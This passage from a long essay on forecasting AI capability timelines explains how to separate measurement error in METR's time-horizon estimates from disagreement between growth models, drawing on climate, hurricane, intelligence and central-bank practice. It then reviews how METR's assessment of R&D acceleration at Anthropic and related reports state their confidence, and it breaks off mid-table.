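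The variance between models is the sum of squared deviations from the mean divided by three, because the three doubling times are the complete list of possibilities. Many spreadsheet functions divide by one less than the number of values, which is correct for a sample but here would reduce measurement error's share to 12%.

The result depends heavily on the target and on the interval for the starting value. The last column below uses METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours. Assuming a log-normal distribution, this gives a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings.

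| Target | Measurement's share, factor of two either way | Measurement's share, 5.3 to 66 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (one doubling) | 74% | 90% |
| 40 hours (a workweek) | 48% | 76% |
| 167 hours (a workmonth) | 16% | 39% |
| 2,000 hours (a workyear) | 5% | 15% |

The log-normal approximation is rough because, on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval extends further above the 12-hour estimate than below it, and its midpoint is 18.7 hours. The share for the workmonth is 39% if the calculation is centred on 12 hours and 48% if it is centred on 18.7 hours, so the forecaster should state which centre the calculation uses.

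Part of the variance comes from both sources together, because the same starting error shifts the forecast by more days under a slow trend than under a fast one. The calculation above assigns this part to measurement. Assigning it to the models lowers measurement's share from 74% to 67% for the nearest target and from 16% to 15% for the workmonth.

The example also treats each doubling time as exact, although METR gives the 131-day figure a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Giving all three doubling times a standard deviation of 10% adds a third source of variance. For the workmonth, the starting value then accounts for 15% of the variance, errors in fitting the trends for 8%, and the choice between trends for 77%. If several of the models share data or assumptions, the forecaster also has to reduce those models' weights before calculating these shares.

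### The split by lead time

Climate scientists use a similar split to show how the contribution of each source of uncertainty changes the further ahead they forecast. In *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) used temperature predictions from 15 climate models under three emission scenarios. They split the uncertainty into natural climate fluctuations, differences between models, and differences between scenarios. According to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2009), natural fluctuations dominate in short-term forecasts, especially for small areas, but average out over time, while the uncertainty from models and scenarios grows.

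For AI, the equivalent is to forecast the horizon on a fixed date instead of the date of a fixed horizon:

> log₂(future horizon) = log₂(present horizon) + time / doubling time

The first term has the same variance at every lead time. The variance of the second grows with the square of the time elapsed. Using the same assumptions as before, measurement's share of the variance falls as follows:

| Lead time | Factor of two either way | 5.3 to 66 hours |
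|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 94% |
| 6 months | 55% | 80% |
| 12 months | 24% | 50% |
| 24 months | 7% | 20% |

The two sources contribute equally after about 7 months with the narrower interval and 12 months with the wider one. This version also works for a growth curve that levels off before the target, because such a curve still gives a horizon for every date.

The comparison with climate is imperfect. Natural climate fluctuations average out, whereas an error in the starting horizon remains in the forecast and only its share of the variance shrinks. Better tests can reduce that error, but research can't remove the climate's fluctuations. The climate split also has a third source, the emission scenario. Its closest equivalent for AI is whether governments or companies deliberately slow development. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume an answer can add slowdown scenarios as another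 source of variance.

### Errors that affect both level and trend

The split assumes that the starting error is independent of the growth rate. This is often false, because the newest measurement is both the starting value and the last point on the trend. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Taken literally, the two estimates imply a doubling time of two months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, there would have been no growth between the two systems.

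A longer record reduces the effect of one wrong measurement on the estimated trend. Suppose that five systems appear four months apart, that horizons really double every four months, and that the newest system's measured horizon is twice its true value. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. If the newest system's measured horizon is 12 hours, the forecaster expects a horizon of one workmonth in 12.7 months, when the correct answer is 19.2. The level error accounts for four months of the difference and the trend error for another 2.5. With 11 systems instead of five, the trend error adds only 0.7 months.

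The two effects push the date in the same direction, so treating them as independent understates the total uncertainty. An analyst can avoid this by redrawing the measurements of all the systems together and using each redraw both to refit the trend and to set the starting value. The variance that the two sources share should have its own line in the results.

The split is also unreliable for models in which AI speeds up its own development. As Rodriguez describes it, if AI does more of the coding and experiments, the next system arrives sooner and does even more of the work. In such a model, we measure the speed-up in the present, but it also affects every later step.

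A simple model shows how an error grows. Suppose that the horizon would double every seven months without AI's help, and that AI's contribution doubles each time the horizon quadruples. Then

> doublings per month = (1 + u × 2^(x/2)) / 7

Here u is the present speed-up minus one, and x is the number of doublings since the start. The speed-ups in the table come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, which puts the pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. For simplicity, the example attributes all of the speed-up to AI. Starting from 12 hours, the horizons after six months are:

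| Present speed-up | If the speed-up stays constant | If it grows with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26 hours | 27 hours |
| 2 | 39 hours | 51 hours |
| 3 | 71 hours | 229 hours |

The highest result is less than three times the lowest if the speed-up is constant, but more than eight times the lowest if it grows. An error in the starting horizon would also change the pace, since the horizon determines how much AI contributes. For a model like this, the forecaster should list the present speed-up as a separate source of uncertainty and publish a run for each plausible value, because a single percentage for "measurement" would hide how much the results depend on the growth rule.

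### The case for publishing only the total

One objection is that the total probability is enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to have a safeguard ready in 12 months needs to know how likely the capability is to arrive by then, and how bad it would be to have the safeguard ready too early or too late. They don't need to know where the uncertainty comes from.

The workmonth example partly supports the objection. Widening the starting interval raises measurement's share of the variance from 16% to 39%, but it raises the chance of reaching the target within 12 months of the starting date only from 25% to 26%. For a single decision with no opportunity to learn more, the two forecasts are practically the same.

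The two cases differ if the decision-maker can pay for better information. Knowing the starting value exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the date to 168 days in both cases. This is a reduction of 16 days with the narrower interval and 48 days with the wider one, so better tests would be worth more with the wider interval. Climate researchers split uncertainty by source for the same purpose. In the conference poster *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change*, Hawkins concludes that improving climate models would reduce total uncertainty more for temperature than for rain and snow.

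Halving the error in the starting value, as estimated from the narrower interval, reduces the standard deviation from 86 days to 58 for a 24-hour target, which is one doubling away, but only from 184 to 172 for a workmonth. An organisation planning for 24-hour tasks therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for better measurements than one planning for month-long projects.

A decision-maker also needs to know the separate parts of a forecast to revise it. If a better success curve lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 8 hours 20 minutes, the chance would fall from 25% to 11%. If new evidence instead ruled out the slowest of the three trends, the chance would rise from 25% to 37%. Someone who knew only the original 25% could not calculate either change.

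A reader also cannot check a total without seeing what went into it. A forecaster who used only the 131-day trend would report a standard deviation of 67 days instead of 184, and a 2% chance of arrival within 12 months instead of 25%.

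## Wording and charts that keep the two apart

A forecaster who has split the uncertainty into its sources still has to write the forecast so that readers can see the split. Other fields have had to do this too, and some have written rules for it.

### Confidence and likelihood in separate sentences

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on separate ratings that authors give to the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that confidence in this sense is not a probability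 and is unrelated to statistical confidence intervals.

Rating agreement separately from evidence suits AI forecasts. When several growth models give similar dates because they all use METR's data, agreement is high but the evidence may still be limited. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when it comes from several independent lines. They also caution that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which arises from incomplete understanding of a system or competing ways of thinking about it. Disagreement between models is a form of structural uncertainty. To keep a group from converging too early, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts.

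The IPCC also tells authors to give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should describe only the evidence and agreement. This rule is harder to adopt because AI forecasters who followed it strictly could publish hardly any probabilities for distant milestones.

US intelligence analysts have more freedom. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, expects them to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also name the causes of the uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. This approach fits AI forecasting better because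 people often have to act before the evidence is robust, and they will have to guess a probability if the forecaster withholds one.

Forecasters should state the probability as a number, because verbal scales differ. ODNI defines "likely" as 55–80%, so an intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues add that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Forecasters should not use 50% that way either.

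Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion. In a critique written in 2019 but not released until 2024, analysts at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies still disagreed about what makes confidence high or low, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The critique gives two invented examples. An analyst could plausibly have moderate confidence in the judgment that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. But it is nonsense to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and have low confidence in that judgment, because near-certainty needs strong evidence. A forecaster with low confidence should therefore not publish a probability of 97%.

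A forecaster can make a confidence rating more definite by stating how far the probability would move if plausible new evidence arrived. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) lists this responsiveness as one of the things confidence might describe. In the earlier workmonth example, a better success curve would cut the probability from 25% to 11%. Stating that shift shows the reader why the 25% estimate deserves a low confidence rating, since one reanalysis could halve it.

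### Where the storm is and where it will go

US hurricane forecasters publish a discussion with each forecast, explaining how they judged the storm's present state and what the models predict. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Gabrielle Discussion Number 2* (2025), they moved the predicted track north, almost entirely because the storm's initial position had jumped. Gabrielle had several swirls and no clear centre, so they used the average position of the swirls and called the forecast highly uncertain until a better centre formed. They also had low confidence in the storm's future strength, but attributed that to considerable disagreement among the models.

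The advisory for the same hour, reposted in Track The Tropics' *2025 Hurricane Season* (2025), gave the storm's position as accurate within 60 nautical miles. Six hours later, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Gabrielle Discussion Number 3* (2025) reported that the centre had re-formed farther north and the circulation was better defined. The uncertainty about the storm's position shrank without any improvement in the models.

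Tropical Storm Melissa had the opposite problem. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), the storm had a well-defined centre, but the models diverged after about two days. The forecasters named the GFS and the HWRF as models that took Melissa northeast, and reported that others had it stalling or drifting west. The storm's strength depended on its track, so uncertainty about the track made the strength uncertain too. AI forecasters can likewise name which growth models give early dates and which give late ones, instead of reporting that "models vary".

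A report can also state measurement error and forecast error on separate lines. A 2020 advisory for Hurricane Delta, reproduced in a user's guide from the National Hurricane Center (2023), lists the storm's position as accurate within 15 nautical miles. Much further down, it lists average track errors of about 150 nautical miles on day four and 175 on day five. A reader can see from these figures that almost none of the day-five error comes from uncertainty about Delta's current position.

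The Center's best-known graphic, the forecast cone, doesn't show this distinction. Forecasters set its width from their track errors over the previous five seasons, so that it should contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Every storm in a season gets the same width at a given lead time, whether its centre is clear, like Melissa's, or muddled, like Gabrielle's. A band built from past errors in AI forecasts would have the same weakness. It might be right on average, but it would not show when the current measurement is unusually poor.

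### Figures that statisticians will revise

Economic forecasters often do not know the present value either, because statisticians revise growth figures for years after publishing them. The GDP chart in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017) shows probability as shaded bands that widen into the future. The bands to the left of a vertical dashed line show how far official figures for past growth might be revised, and those to the right show uncertainty about future growth.

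Showing uncertainty about past data does not make a forecast accurate. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the Bank of England's fan charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should, but less so for GDP. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the fan charts, partly because more direct methods could convey the same information. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) comes with projections for separate scenarios as well as a central projection. AI forecasters should keep the fan chart's way of showing uncertainty about the past and use separate lines for future scenarios.

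In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015), the economist Charles Manski divides errors in the starting value into three classes.

| Manski's class | In official statistics | In a capability measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitory statistical uncertainty | an early GDP estimate that later data will change | a first horizon estimate, before the evaluator has finished all the runs | wait for the update |
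| Permanent statistical uncertainty | a survey with a limited sample or missing answers | long tasks that no person has ever completed under timed conditions | collect different data |
| Conceptual uncertainty | doubt about how to adjust employment for the season | doubt about whether a cheating attempt counts as a success | choose a definition and state it |

The remedies added to Manski's scheme are the main reason to use it. Readers can't act on "the horizon is uncertain," but if they know it is uncertain because evaluators disagree about how to count cheating, they can see that more test runs won't help.

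Hurricane forecasters sometimes face conceptual uncertainty too. In *Tropical Storm Philippe Discussion Number 21*, Cangialosi and Reinhart (2023) placed the storm's centre roughly midway between two rotating features at different heights. They had very low confidence in this position and thought Philippe might no longer have a well-defined centre. They needed a single point to start a track from, but someone forecasting AI capabilities can start a separate run from each of GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons, one for each way of counting cheating.

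Manski's classes cover only uncertainty about the current value, not disputes about future growth, so a forecaster still needs separate words for model disagreement.

### Experiments on readers

Forecasters can probably state uncertainty about present facts without losing much of their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read about topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was verbal. This supports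 printing "12 hours (9 to 16)" instead of "roughly 12 hours, though this is uncertain".

Disagreement between sources seems to hurt their credibility more than ambiguity does. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) compared conflicting sources with ambiguous ones across three studies. In an AI version of this comparison, two ambiguous analysts would both answer "2028 or 2032", while two conflicting analysts would answer 2028 and 2032 respectively. Each pair leaves the same two dates open. Smithson's participants generally preferred the ambiguous sources and found them more credible. The preference was marked when the outcome was good, but participants were almost evenly split when it was bad. Readers who hope for advanced AI and readers who fear it might therefore react differently to the same disagreement.

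The closest match to AI forecasting is Benjamin and Budescu's *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing of Climate Models Projections* (2018). Participants saw experts' projections of sea-level rise that were precise but conflicting, imprecise but in agreement, or both imprecise and conflicting, then gave their own estimates and ranges. They rated the precise but conflicting projections worst. When the projections were both imprecise and conflicting, participants' ranges were narrower than the projections warranted. A forecaster who reports a poor measurement and wide disagreement between models should therefore also state the combined result, because readers may be too confident if they combine the two themselves.

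Gustafson and Rice's *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) found a similar pattern across published studies. Technical uncertainty, such as an error range, had either positive effects or no effect on readers, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects.

These results give forecasters an incentive to hide a dispute between models inside one wide band, since they will probably look more credible than if they showed the dispute. But trust is the wrong measure if readers learn less from the forecast they trust more. When models disagree, it is right for readers to trust any single date somewhat less.

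It is unclear how far the experiments apply to AI forecasts. Most measured the trust, preferences or estimates of people with no decision to make, and none used AI forecasts. Officials and investors who follow AI already know that experts disagree, so a forecaster may lose little trust by repeating it. The experiments also did not test whether readers could tell which kind of uncertainty mattered more. An organisation could check this cheaply by showing readers a forecast and asking whether better tests of today's systems or another year of data would change it more.

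### A statement in five parts

The following form of words combines these practices:

1. **Present value:** "The best public system has a [50% or 80%] horizon of [value] on [test suite, version], with a 95% interval from [low] to [high]."
2. **What the interval omits:** "The interval leaves out [source of error], which could change the value to [value]."
3. **Range across models:** "Starting from [value], [model] reaches the target in [time] and [model] in [time]."
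4. **What the models share:** "All the models use [data] and assume [assumption]."
5. **Overall judgment:** "The probability of reaching the target by [date] is [number]. Confidence in this figure is [rating] because [reason]."

In the third part, every model starts from the same present value, because otherwise the range mixes model disagreement with measurement error. The last part has two sentences, following ODNI's rule. It should give a reason that refers to one of the earlier parts and, where possible, include what evidence would change the probability.

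The four statements below use invented measurements. All have a present estimate of 12 hours and the same target, a 50% horizon of 167 hours (a workmonth) on the same test suite within 18 months. The interval around the estimate is 9 to 16 hours when the measurement is good and 4 to 36 hours when it is poor. The models' doubling times are 120, 131 and 142 days when they agree, and METR's 89, 131 and 196 days when they disagree. The probabilities weight the models equally and treat each doubling time as exact.

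Good measurement, models agree:

> The best public system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 9 to 16. These figures count suspected cheating as failure, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that choice. Counting it as success would give 13 hours. Starting from 12 hours, three growth models reach 167 hours in 15 to 18 months. All three use results from one test suite and assume a constant doubling time. The probability of reaching 167 hours within 18 months is 86%. Confidence in this figure is medium because the starting value is well measured, but nobody has checked the growth rate against independent data.

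Poor measurement, models agree:

> The best public system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 36 hours, because few of the tasks are long enough for the system to fail. The interval doesn't include errors in the human task times, most of which are estimates. Starting from 12 hours, three growth models reach 167 hours in 15 to 18 months. An error in the starting value would shift all three dates in the same direction. The probability of reaching 167 hours within 18 months is 68%, but confidence in this figure is low because the starting value is uncertain. A precise measurement of 12 hours would raise the probability to 86%, and one of 8 hours would lower it to 33%.

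Good measurement, models disagree:

> The best public system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 9 to 16. The interval leaves out the effect of a larger computing budget, which could raise the horizon. Growing from 12 hours to 167 would take 11 months at the pace since 2024, 16 months at the pace since 2023 and 24 months at the pace since 2019. These estimates are all based on a constant pace. The probability of reaching 167 hours within 18 months is 65%. Confidence in this probability is low because it depends on which pace continues. Ruling out the slowest pace would raise it to 98%, and ruling out the fastest would lower it to 48%.

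Poor measurement, models disagree:

> The best public system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 4 to 36. The interval does not account for a dispute over how to score several of the longest tasks. Going from 12 to 167 hours would take 11 months if the pace since 2024 continues, or 24 months at the pace since 2019. All the forecasting models use the same test suite, so changing it could alter both the starting value and every trend. The probability of reaching 167 hours within 18 months is 60%. Confidence in this figure is very low because the starting value and the growth rate are both in doubt. Confirming the 12-hour estimate precisely would raise the probability only to 65%.

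The second and third statements give almost the same probability, 68% and 65%, but readers would need different evidence to refine each estimate. Better tests would help with the second, while the third requires evidence about growth, and measuring the present horizon again would help little.

The first case does not warrant high confidence, even though it has no apparent problems. The rating could go up if data from an unrelated set of tasks showed the same growth rate.

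ODNI wants the main message at the start, so a summary should open with the fifth part and leave the other four for the text below. A one-line summary can still give the reason for low confidence, as in "68% within 18 months; confidence low because today's horizon is poorly measured."

### Drawing the forecast

A chart can keep the two sources apart if its vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling takes up the same height. An error in the starting value then moves a model's whole line up or down without changing its slope. Model disagreement changes the slopes, so the lines spread apart. The third statement above gives these lines:

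| Months from now | Pace since 2024 | Pace since 2023 | Pace since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 | 50 hours | 32 hours | 23 hours |
| 12 | 206 hours | 83 hours | 44 hours |
| 18 | 856 hours | 218 hours | 83 hours |

The measurement interval from 9 to 16 hours spans 0.8 doublings and belongs on the last observed point as a vertical bar. Extending it along any one forecast line produces a band that still spans 0.8 doublings after 18 months, when the outer forecast lines are 3.4 doublings apart.

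Past measurements also need error bars, because evaluators revise them much as statisticians revise GDP. A vertical dashed line can mark the last measurement, as in the Bank of England's charts. If the test suite changed, the series should have a gap at that point and new symbols after it, so that readers do not mistake the effect of different tasks for a change in the rate of progress.

Each model should have its own line, labelled with its rule ("doubles every 131 days") and its weight if the weights are unequal. Shading the area between the outer lines would mislead readers, who tend to take the middle of a shaded area as the most likely outcome even when hardly any models predict it. A curve that levels off below the target should stay on the chart, labelled "never reaches target", since a chart showing only arrival dates would omit it.

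A chart should show a lower bound with an open-ended mark. METR's "at least 16 hours" could be a hollow triangle at 16 hours, with an arrow pointing up and no bar at the top. The line through the measured points should not connect to the triangle, or several bounds in a row will look like a plateau. Where the value depends on a definition, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chart should show a labelled mark for each definition at the same date. A single bar from 11 to 270 hours would wrongly suggest random error around a middle value.

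### Common faults

Most faulty statements need only a few more words. The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One band for everything | "2027 to 2034 (90% interval)" | Add the interval on the present value and the dates from each model |
| Low confidence without a reason | "We have low confidence in this forecast." | "Confidence is low because only five of the 31 longest tasks have human timings." |
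| Confidence mixed with likelihood | "We are fairly confident that this is likely by 2028." | "The probability by 2028 is 70%. Confidence in this figure is medium because…" |
| Ignorance written as 50% | "It could go either way." | State that the evidence does not favour any figure, and what evidence would |
| Agreement counted as proof | "All five models point to 2028." | "All five models point to 2028, and four of them use the same data." |
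| False precision | "The median is 14 March 2028." | Round to the quarter or year that the interval supports |

A single band that combines measurement error and model disagreement is the hardest format to correct later, so the forecaster should save the separate runs before merging them, even if the published version has room only for the one band.

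## How AI forecast reports state their confidence

Readers of a published forecast can check whether the forecasters give the measurement error on the present value, show how much growth models disagree, report the two separately, and state what they left out. Most well-known reports on AI progress do some of these things well, but few do all of them.

### METR's time-horizon page

METR does best on the first and last questions. It publishes an interval with each time horizon, and since May 2026 its chart has had a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Readers can infer that a plotted value of 20 hours is a poor starting point for a forecast, but not whether it is more likely too high or too low. METR could have helped by adding that readers should treat such values as lower bounds.

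METR also states the limits of its measurements. It warns readers not to take its list as "a complete record of the most capable models", and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The page is weaker on growth, because METR's comparison of growth curves stops at systems released by March 2025. Someone reading the page in autumn 2026 could easily assume that the comparison includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR also describes the 50% horizon as the task length at which it would "predict with 50% confidence" that a system succeeds. That 50% is the likelihood of success, and confidence in it should be lower for 20-hour tasks than for one-hour tasks, because the suite has far fewer 20-hour tasks.

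Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Panels, scenarios and indexes

The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Half the experts gave a higher figure and half a lower one. The 80% is not the share of experts who expect AGI.

The panel's median date of 2050 does not show how unsure the experts are. Imagine two panels with that median. In the first, every expert names 2050 with a standard deviation of 20 years. In the second, half the experts name 2031 and half 2069, each with a standard deviation of six years. The pooled standard deviation is about 20 years in both cases, but it comes from each expert's own uncertainty in the first panel and mostly from disagreement between experts in the second. If AGI has not arrived by 2043, the experts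 who named 2031 will almost certainly be wrong, while the first panel will have learned much less. An institute that asks each expert for a range as well as a median can use the law of total variance to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement and publish both.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and much faster progress up to 2030 as all plausible. This shows the model disagreement openly, which suits a document that many governments have to accept. But the report gives no probabilities for these scenarios, so planners can't tell from it how likely each one is, and readers who already expect progress to level off or accelerate sharply will find support for their view.

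Epoch AI's ECI ranks systems by score, but the distance between two scores depends on how the statistical model spaces hard tasks relative to easy ones. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If another reasonable assumption puts the hard tasks half as far apart, the second rise is also 10 points and the acceleration disappears. The error in each system's score does not include this uncertainty about spacing, so a claim of acceleration on such an index needs a second range that covers the choice of scale.

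### METR's two ranges for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives two ranges for what looks like the same quantity. The first comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

> acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

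The second range is a judgment. In the summary that thezvi quotes, METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its systems on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The first range is narrower mainly because it leaves out more of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each system's score, not the choice of systems or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR tried other assumptions and said most fit the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also repeated the analysis with every developer's systems included. The 1.7 below is Anthropic's own figure, which Infobae traces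 to the technical document for Haiku 5.5.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' systems included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest internal systems | 1.7 |
| A jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

Two rows include values below 1.5, the bottom of the published interval. METR suggests that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. A forecaster who accepts the first explanation should use a lower acceleration.

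The last row is informal, since dprkay had an AI system redraw METR's chart and left out one family of Anthropic's models. It is still useful because it separates a one-time jump in level from a change in trend. Anyone who attributes part of the past year's rise to a jump from Mythos should therefore expect slower growth from here than on METR's line. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not against a jump followed by a moderate change of pace.

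The judged range includes most of these alternatives, but not 1.1. Measured as a ratio, it is about a third wider than the 95% interval, and two-thirds of the extra width is on the low side. Progress that used to take two years now takes between 9 and 16 months under the 95% interval, and between 8 and 18 months under the judged range.

The judged range also draws on evidence that a curve fit cannot include, such as interviews with Anthropic's staff and internal measures of research progress. This evidence includes informal Slack polls in which staff said the best internal system made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

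METR gives no probability for the second range, so "would not be surprised" could describe the ends of an 80% interval or of a 50% interval. If METR's view is a log-normal distribution centred on two, the chance that Anthropic has barely accelerated, with a true figure below 1.1, is about 3% for an 80% interval and 17% for a 50% interval.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Few forecasters are as open as METR about the conditions they worked under. Its report begins by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted categories as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of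 how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company.

Outsiders can redraw the index chart, as dprkay did, but they cannot check the central judgment of about two or METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers also cannot tell which conclusion the hidden evidence supports. thezvi takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations", and its judgment almost exactly matched the existing benchmark results. Readers cannot tell whether the hidden evidence confirmed those results independently or came from similar tests and shared their errors, in which case the agreement adds little.

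Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that explaining the speed-up risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason to withhold methods and internal metrics, but a much weaker one to withhold how far METR's staff disagreed. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. A table with each member's central estimate and range would show how much they disagreed while revealing very little about how Anthropic trains its systems.

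Redaction can make a forecast less informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could tell that the factor was below 2, but not whether it was closer to 1.2 or 1.97. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

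A factor of two matters because Anthropic's scaling policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July systems were low, but considers it "plausible" that those systems had already crossed its early warning threshold. When a central estimate is that close to a threshold, the forecaster should give the probability that the true value is above it, because saying only "not yet" hides that the probability is close to 50%.

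### A model's output and the forecaster's own view

A statistical model produced METR's figure of 1.9, while "around twice" is the staff's judgment after considering everything else. Forecasts of future dates also need to separate the model's output from the forecasters' judgment, because the output holds only if the model is right.

The AI Futures Project's November update partly shows the separation. Lifland and colleagues give an overall view as well as a date for each method. Their full model's early date comes only from the runs that match METR's report. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

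Discarding the other runs updates the forecast inside the model, but an outcome that unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose that a forecaster was 90% sure of a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and that some unknown alternative would have given it 40%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is right falls to

> (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 47%

The model's date should then get only about half the weight in the overall view. The alternative could imply even faster progress or an error in measuring the speed-up, so the overall view should widen in both directions. Forecasters who publish both views should say which doubts explain the gap between them.

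*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) labels a model's output with unusual care. Cotra, who works at METR, says at the top that she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her subtitle reads, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She states the growth assumption with "if" and uses "naive" to mark the result as something other than her settled forecast. A reader can infer that fast compounding leads to very early dates, but the subtitle gives no probability that the compounding will happen.

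Cotra's argument also shows how quickly an input's uncertainty can grow. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and through better software. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, software must have sped up by more than a factor of two to double the total. Better software in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. Her first steps amount to

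> software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's share of normal progress

> researcher speed-up = (software speed-up)²

If software normally supplies half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 2 requires researchers to be 9 times as fast. After accounting for diminishing returns, Cotra settles on about 10, which she calls very uncertain. METR judges the overall speed-up to be between 1.3 and 3. Under the same formulas, those values correspond to researcher speed-ups of 2.6 and 25, so the ratio between the ends of the range grows from 2.3 to almost ten. A forecast based on the researcher speed-up needs this wider range, even if its author is sure of every step in the calculation.

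### "Around twice as fast" in the press

Many readers learned of METR's estimate from a wire story. NDTV's version, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, reports that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" but gives neither range. The table compares NDTV's version with another version of the same story and two other accounts.

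| | 95% interval | Judged range | Limited to well-specified tasks | Disagreement in METR's team | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ETV Bharat | no | no | yes | no | yes |
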